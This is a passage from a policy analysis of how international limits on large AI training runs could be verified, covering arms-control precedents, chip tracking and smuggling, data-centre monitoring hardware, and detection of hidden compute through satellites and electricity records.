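Suppose G = 100, S = 20 and k = 2. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitor needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the monitor needs at least an 88 per cent chance. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, even when they are no more valuable.

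In the model, access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitor learns so much that it would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If that limit came at a detection rate of 50 per cent, an agreement could cover the slower weapon in this example but not the faster one.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the model optimistically assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a secret effort succeeds. That did not happen with Soviet germ weapons, and it might not happen with an AI system that its owner used quietly.

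Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why Saddam obstructed inspectors even though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam's life, so anyone who investigated it thoroughly would have learned how to reach him. He kept inspectors away from his palaces, and Washington took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman say that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, which is probably too strong, since some American officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

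Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear about any new one. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that inspections would reveal its own deficiencies.

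### Two properties of a technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied which technologies make this trade-off worst. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

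They applied these questions to 24 technologies. Some appear more than once because they changed over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits checked by satellite | Warships, tanks, aircraft: limits checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials: a ban on weapons with intrusive inspections | Modern biotechnology, anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

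Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand box the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in it, and it has no means of verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses the example of a fermenter to explain why verification is difficult. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and it may be in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but they are few and mostly separate from everything else, so a country can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its army or economy.

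Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites to launch satellites and test missiles. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads, so satellites could distinguish them well enough to verify limits on missiles. Spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

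The scheme explains a good deal, but Vaynman and Volpe had to use their own judgement to classify each technology, knowing how the negotiations had turned out. They also accept that politics matters. The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks inspectors partly because governments disagreed about export controls and commercial secrets, and the United States rejected a proposed verification system.

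### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban of 1963 is the clearest example of politics and technology mixing. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to end all tests. Instruments could detect most underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

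The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed in the summer of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Both countries went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests underground.

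Allowing seven inspections a year instead of three could have nearly doubled the chance of visiting the site of a secret test. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 doubtful tremors in a year and that ten were tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 27 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 53 per cent chance with seven. But neither government chose its number by this kind of calculation. As Daley says, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

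Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also keep raising the standard for detecting violations. An underground nuclear explosion could be muffled, but this was hard to do and experts disagreed about how well it would work. Opponents assumed it would work well and argued that any chance of undetected cheating was too much. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of being caught. The two sides also disagreed about how much risk was tolerable, which could not be resolved by scientific evidence alone.

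Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks AI would make this kind of dispute worse because each difficulty worsens the others. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance. Each fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave each side unsure whether the other is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

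Better monitoring technology may not break this loop, and could even make an agreement harder to reach. An AI system that can find signs of a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also work out from them how fast a laboratory is progressing or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government also has to consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

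Daley's main remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that lets the country check what the inspectors collected. He also wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to test such systems together before negotiating positions are fixed. Scientists from many countries collaborated in this way on monitoring nuclear tests and developed much of the system that now detects explosions, but it took them two decades.

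The argument is plausible, but Daley offers it as a warning and has no evidence yet of how strong the loop would be. In the 1980s the superpowers overcame similar fears about missile inspections once both governments judged the risk of spying acceptable. Daley also assumes that both countries want advance warning of what the other is building. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the race has little reason to take part.

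### Where AI training falls

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and both armies and companies will use AI for many purposes. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that this means responding only after the damage is done. Like a ban on use alone, this might be enough for some autonomous weapons but not for superintelligence.

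Training a very large model is easier to observe than AI in general because it uses thousands of chips. Daley places it "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. How easily inspectors can tell banned training from permitted activity depends partly on what the ban forbids. If they must separate dangerous training from harmless training on the same chips, they face the same problem as weapons inspectors examining a fermenter, which has both peaceful and military uses. Enforcing a size limit is more like looking for battleships, although a large data centre may be running existing models for customers instead of training a new one.

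A single cluster has many uses under either rule. It may run commercial products, scientific research and intelligence analysis, and its owners would not want a rival's inspectors to learn about any of them. There is little direct precedent for limiting the chips themselves. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study and know of no international agreement that limits them.

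A ban on large training runs therefore most resembles limits on warships and aircraft, for which states have relied on their own intelligence and admitted inspectors only under tight restrictions. That may change if better training methods let a forbidden project use a cluster small enough to look no different from thousands of ordinary ones.

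## Checking declared chips and data centres

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, enforcing a limit on AI computing involves three tasks: stopping the chips that inspectors already monitor from doing forbidden work, making sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and finding any chips that somebody has already hidden. The first two are more manageable because inspectors know about the equipment. As a crude last resort, inspectors who can't tell what a data centre is doing can insist that its owner switch it off, and they can easily confirm that thousands of chips are drawing no power. But the owner would lose the use of equipment worth billions of dollars, so governments would accept a ban more readily if inspectors could check permitted work while it continued.

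### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes the chips unusually easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies logic chips with data, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into one unit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023.

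Monitors could track a chip from its manufacture until it is destroyed at the end of its life. At the TSMC factory, they would compare the number of silicon wafers entering the production line with the number of working chips leaving it, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. After packaging, the chip would get an entry in a registry. A serial number is easy to copy, so some researchers hope to identify chips by tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture, though Ansari says this needs more work. The manufacturer would then test the chip and send it to a company that builds servers, which would ship the finished server to a declared site. An inspector there would check the chip against the registry, and other inspectors would return at random times.

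Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector looks for k of them at random, the chance of discovering the problem is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a site has registered 10,000 chips and 200 are missing. An inspector who checks 150 has a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some are gone. If only 20 are missing, the inspector has to check about 1,500 to have the same chance. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave only 16 H100s unmonitored, so inspectors would need to detect a loss of 20, which makes even this simple job ten times larger.

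Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking of this kind would be enough to control new chips today, because governments could halt production at any factory that monitors couldn't watch. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether companies would tolerate the tracking or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

The number of suppliers may not stay small either. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the policy doesn't seem to have changed China's drive to build its own AI hardware. Monitors could work in Chinese factories too if China joined a treaty, but if it stayed out and managed to make advanced chips, monitoring TSMC would reveal little about what chips China had.

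### Smuggling as a test

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. These export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and the results so far are poor. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "indisputable" that chips were reaching unauthorised countries, although nobody knows exactly how many.

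Individual smuggling cases can be large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If they performed like H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in under four days. The Heritage Foundation opinion piece *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts smuggled sales at $2.5 billion. That would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, or fewer if the figure includes other server hardware.

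The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that American prosecutors announced new charges on December 8, 2026, in a case about Nvidia servers. They allege that the defendants diverted servers to China, including to customers with military ties, and deceived American inspectors about equipment that had already left. No court has ruled on the allegations. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are at large. If the allegations are true, inspectors who only look at equipment can be fooled, so they need to test that it works and that it matches the registry.

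But this record reflects weak tracking. An expert told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the American controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips go after their first export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the bureau is extremely short of resources. The government has sometimes resorted to hiding location trackers in shipments that looked risky, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

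A treaty would have one big advantage over export controls. Because the receiving country would also have promised to register its chips, a smuggler would have to hide from two governments instead of one. That advantage disappears if the receiving government is the customer, and a state planning a secret programme could pay very well. Past smuggling despite export controls suggests that such a state could obtain chips secretly under a treaty too.

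### Where is the chip?

Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so a chip that replies after t seconds is at most 150,000 × t km away. If it replies to a server in Singapore within 0.004 seconds, it is no more than 600 km from Singapore and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy, so someone has to check in person.

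Researchers broadly agree that verifying the location of AI chips could work. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software for this was feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari quotes its estimate of less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. CSET's later, more cautious assessment describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for inspectors and make smuggling more expensive, but says its serious shortcomings have had too little attention.

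Congress is considering whether to require something like it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's own staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

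The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 is fairly loose. It gives officials up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and lets them choose among location checks, audits and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, when they should be random or short-notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

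Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, install and move chips. Other critics fear government surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion. This arrangement may reassure American customers, but it would be useless in a treaty because China would have no reason to rely on Nvidia's word. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, while China would want to know about the much larger number that stay in the United States.

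### What the chips are doing

Suppose a company has registered a site with 10,000 H100 chips and says it is running an existing chatbot for customers. Most of the proposed bans would allow this but prohibit training a powerful new model on the same chips. An inspector visiting the site would see the same racks of servers in either case.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for checking compliance. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six "layers" of verification. The layers are largely separate, so a failure in one need not ruin the others. They are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not for small clusters.

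| Layer | What it could prove | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | which code and data produced a model or an answer | basic versions on sale, but probably not secure against a determined state |
| Network taps between chips | whether the traffic matches the declared work | needs development; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | that declared results are genuine and account for all the computing | needs better methods of analysis and secure places to run them |
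| Whistleblower programmes | violations that employees know about and report | could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews with staff | violations that employees reveal by accident | could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | violations at declared or hidden sites, without the host's help | in use already; hard for other countries to check |

The last three depend on people rather than equipment. They are the quickest to set up and matter most for undeclared work.

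Checks on the chip itself would build on two existing security features. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing lets it process data that its operator can't read. Together they could let a chip sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model without either side having to reveal its secrets to the other.

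A chip that counted its own operations would make a compute limit much easier to enforce. Ansari notes that the H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the total. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

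Monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready sooner because companies could attach them to chips already in use. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data, and this shows in their power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training from such measurements with 95 per cent accuracy, but the operators weren't trying to hide anything. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless jobs, an inspector at a site with 1,000 of them would have 50 false alarms to investigate. Training also looks more like ordinary use than it used to, because companies now rely on reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time running a model to generate answers.

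Baker and colleagues therefore want to use sensors for a more exact check, which they call compute accounting. An inspector estimates from power use how much computing the site has done, subtracts the work the owner has declared, and asks about any remainder. The larger the site and the stricter the ban, the more accurate the estimate must be. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 5 per cent of this is unexplained, the missing 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a run that the draft treaty forbids. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the error would have to be below 0.3 per cent to rule out such a run. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the looser proposals use, a 5 per cent error would hardly matter.

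To check a developer's declarations, an inspector can ask it to save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the code and data used in between. The inspector then picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and sees whether the result closely matches the next copy.

The formula for missing chips applies here too. If a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and lied about a tenth of them, repeating 30 intervals gives a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one lie and uses 3 per cent of the original computing. This assumes that a repeat always exposes a false record. Baker and colleagues say that a developer might fake some records well enough to pass, and that researchers still need to develop further tests to prevent this.

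**Inspectors on site.** Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today because it needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, look for unexplained cables, service the cameras and check the meters for tampering. They can also visit during construction to confirm that a building has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But inspection takes a lot of staff, and inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating. They are mainly useful for making the other measurements trustworthy.

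### What would have to be built

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They reached this view under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training over many small sites, methods would improve quickly, and the rules would have to cover secret government work.

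Rival governments would first need verification hardware inside the data centres and a neutral data centre that they build and guard together, so that each is confident the other can't steal anything from it or rig its results.

The hardware would record fingerprints of the data passing through a site. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string and check that it matches. The inspectors collect only fingerprints. When they want to check something, the owner sends the matching data to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm the fingerprints, repeat some of the work and test whether it obeyed the rules. Ideally, the inspectors learn only the result of that test.

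Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed such a device for the point where a data centre's network connects to the outside world. Neither government has to trust the other's electronics, because each can watch what the other's part of the device sends. Inspectors who checked 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

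The design still needs testing. It makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data centre but doesn't stop the work itself, and it depends on inspectors being sure that the results have no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that some information could still escape through the device itself, and that preventing this depends on unfinished research.

The timetable seems believable for the devices, since Harack and colleagues think hardware outside the chip could take as little as several months of concentrated work, though they expect new features on the chips themselves to take several years. The neutral data centre may be harder than either, because rival intelligence agencies would have to approve every part of it. Early funding was tiny by industry standards. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and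 between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware controls more generally.

Delay also makes dangerous training runs harder to catch, because better training methods need less computation. In their forecast table, Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort. If training methods kept becoming six times more efficient each year, equipment designed to catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would by then have to catch one of about 10²² FLOP.

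### Protecting secrets

Fear that inspectors will learn secrets has defeated many earlier arms agreements, and AI data centres hold customers' data, unpublished methods and model files that are very expensive to produce. Fingerprints and a neutral data centre would remove much of the risk, if they work as intended. The monitoring devices could be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on simple, open designs, scan the finished devices and take some apart at random. Some information would still leak, because power meters reveal how busy a site is and an enemy could use a registry to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases and accepted the risk.

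Intelligence agencies will be the hardest to persuade, because they would have to send their most sensitive data to a building that foreign engineers had helped to design, on the promise that only a yes-or-no answer would leave it. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start putting AI equipment in separate buildings from other secret hardware, which would at least let inspectors see the AI equipment without seeing the rest. This would cost little, and a government could do it long before there was any treaty.

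### Old chips and security flaws

Millions of chips in use today lack the features needed for secure on-chip verification. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Meters and network taps are a more realistic option because they can monitor a chip without relying on features built into it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that it is an open question whether such devices would work in every case. Owners might have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't monitor.

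New chips may not be secure either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security feature that had a high official certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in confidential computing and related protections, counting both its own technologies and AMD's. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but a flaw in the silicon usually remains until someone replaces the chip. Security can improve, and iPhones have become much harder to break into over the past decade. But a government trying to defeat a chip's protections would have far more money and skill than a student, and it would have the chips in its own buildings.

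Ansari proposes a more modest standard, in which hardware has to reveal tampering rather than prevent it. Nuclear inspectors use seals on containers in a similar way. Someone can break a seal, but inspectors can see that it was broken. An owner who couldn't explain a damaged device would have violated the agreement, whether or not anyone found a forbidden model.

Some designers want to build chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. This could prevent violations as well as detect them, even at a hidden site. But it would also give whoever issues the licences power over another country's economy and armed forces. Ansari expects many states to refuse. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, but a security flaw in the licensing system could let a hostile state or a criminal disable chips around the world.

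Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues rely on combining them. If three independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88 per cent. That is more than the 63 per cent that was enough to deter the developer in the earlier example, who saw no danger in the technology. Real checks wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that had found a way round one would be working on the others too. It could also choose where to cheat. If inspectors would catch 88 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site and face a 30 per cent chance of detection.

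## Finding hidden data centres

The 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site is only an assumption in that example. In practice the chance depends mostly on the site's size. A secret data centre with a million H100s would need about 1,000 megawatts of electricity and would be one of the largest in the world, while 16 H100s fit in a single equipment rack. Inspectors can count the chips that manufacturers have sold and try to trace them, or they can look for the buildings.

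### Counting the missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use chip counts from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

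That million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work for owners too small for analysts to notice. Hiding them all in one place would be hard, because a million H100s need about as much power as the most power-hungry AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, an Amazon site in Indiana whose computers draw 1,037 megawatts. But a million chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

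The count is not very precise. Epoch AI's ownership estimates rely mainly on chip makers' revenue, analysts' reports and press coverage, according to its *Methodology*. In April 2026 the institute corrected an error that had inflated the holdings of "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog*. The correction was as large as the quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as missing. Treaty inspectors should be able to make a more precise count, because they could demand the manufacturers' sales records. Even those might not show where a chip ended up, since Nvidia often sells through server makers and other intermediaries.

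Smuggling is separate evidence of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Some may be in well-known Chinese data centres, so they are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Still, if smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of chips across a border, inspectors could plausibly have to look for a million.

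The number of untraced chips is also likely to grow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If the untraced share stayed constant, a million missing H100-equivalents would become about 2.5 million in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this growth would stop once an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips sold before tracking began. That is a good reason to start tracking early, even if the rest of a treaty takes years to negotiate.

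To find chips, inspectors need to find the building that houses them, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers ownership but not location or use, and many AI developers rent their computing power.

### What satellites can show

Epoch AI also keeps a list of large AI data centres, which it finds with satellite images, building permits and news reports. In November 2025 the list covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026 it covered 46 per cent, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the list gives a range of 30 to 79 per cent. This is impressive for a small institute working mostly from public information. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and also have human sources.

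But most of the owners weren't hiding their data centres. Epoch AI's researchers usually learn roughly where a site is before they look at images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory might have one of these, but a site with all three is usually a data centre.

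The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside. At a Google site in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Their estimates of computing power use were between 77 and 118 per cent of reference figures from other evidence. That is accurate enough to detect an owner declaring only half of a site's real capacity, but not a few hundred extra chips at a very large site.

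Satellite images are particularly good for checking what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site that had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints.

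The Federation's report is less optimistic about searching for unknown sites. It warns that even data centres of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look too much like other large buildings for an analyst to find without already knowing their locations. It describes automated searching as still mainly a concept.

A 2025 experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer was more encouraging. Clymer built a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to recognise data centres from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every site in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents on this result.

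The sample was too small to rule out satellites being of some use below 10 megawatts. A program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Likewise, a perfect score on a few large sites doesn't guarantee that the program will find the next one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

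Clymer's result is compatible with the Federation's doubts, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A 2018 government survey counted 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, analysts would have 5,900 false alarms to check.

Cooling is another reason to expect that data centres below 10 megawatts will be hard to find. All the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment for removing it looks less unusual at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes.

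| Site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chiller plants | very, on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | air-cooled chillers | similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have them |

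Infrared images may help find the larger sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly, whereas most buildings warm up and cool down. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution. But neither kind of image is likely to distinguish AI chips from other computers, so Baker and colleagues think satellite images would be most useful combined with inspections of suspect sites.

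All these limits assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and even the smallest of these could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in a day or two. They stress that nobody has studied deliberate concealment very thoroughly. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged that hiding data centres underwater, which had worried some analysts, was comparatively unlikely, though not impossible.

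Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more confident that large sites can be found, and argues that a frontier-scale data centre is too big and uses too much power to hide. Rahman worries more that developers may be able to spread a training run over many small sites.

### What the electricity grid can show

Small sites are hard to recognise from above, but they still use a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether American electricity companies could find sites with as few as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unregistered.

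Parshall assumes one kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, plus 60 per cent for cooling, so a 16-chip site would use about 26 kilowatts. That is as much as about 20 average American homes, which use 1.2 kilowatts each. It would stand out on a household meter, and Parshall considers a site in a private home very unlikely.

(Koopmanschap and Barten allow less for cooling. By Parshall's figures, 10 megawatts would supply only about 6,000 H100s, so satellites might be able to find somewhat smaller clusters than they suggest. Improvements in chips work the other way. As chips do more computing with each kilowatt, a site just below 10 megawatts will become more powerful without becoming any easier to see.)

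A small AI site with its own business meter would also stand out, because it runs day and night. Most businesses use much less electricity when they are closed, so their average use is about half their peak. Parshall looked at 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average and found only six whose average was typically above 90 per cent of their peak. In a computer model of the country's commercial buildings, about eight in 492,000 were that steady. Inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings of this size to check nationwide if the six are representative, but hardly any if the model is right. Both estimates leave out buildings that use between 25 and 50 kilowatts, which would include the smallest AI sites, so the real list would be longer.

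Electricity companies already use their data to look for hidden cannabis farms. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. A 16-chip AI site would use about seven times that threshold. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kilowatts each, much like a small AI site. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. The comparison with AI sites isn't perfect, because this method detects stolen electricity and would miss a site that paid for its power.

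### How many doors to knock on

A small site is harder to find if it shares an electricity meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that electricity records alone would not reveal such a site, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts at random. If the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden site, about 235,000 places in the United States could host 16 chips.

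Parshall then calculates how many visits would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a scattered network within two years. In the last column, Parshall drops the assumption that inspectors can treat all possible hosts alike, and allows for developers who put small sites inside much larger businesses.

| Size of training run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, less favourable case |
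|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

It may seem odd that the largest run needs the fewest inspections, but a larger run needs more sites, and finding any one of them counts as success. The formula for missing chips applies again, with f as the share of possible hosts that inspectors visit and m as the number of hidden sites:

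1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With 13 sites, inspectors have to visit about a fifth of possible hosts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site. With 1,313 sites, they need to visit only about one host in 440.

Fewer, larger sites would still be hard to hide, because few businesses use enough electricity to host them. A site with 2,048 chips draws about 3.3 megawatts, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand places in the United States could absorb that load. Inspectors could find such a site with 329 visits a year. To complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site in two years, a developer would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and satellites could easily detect a site that size.

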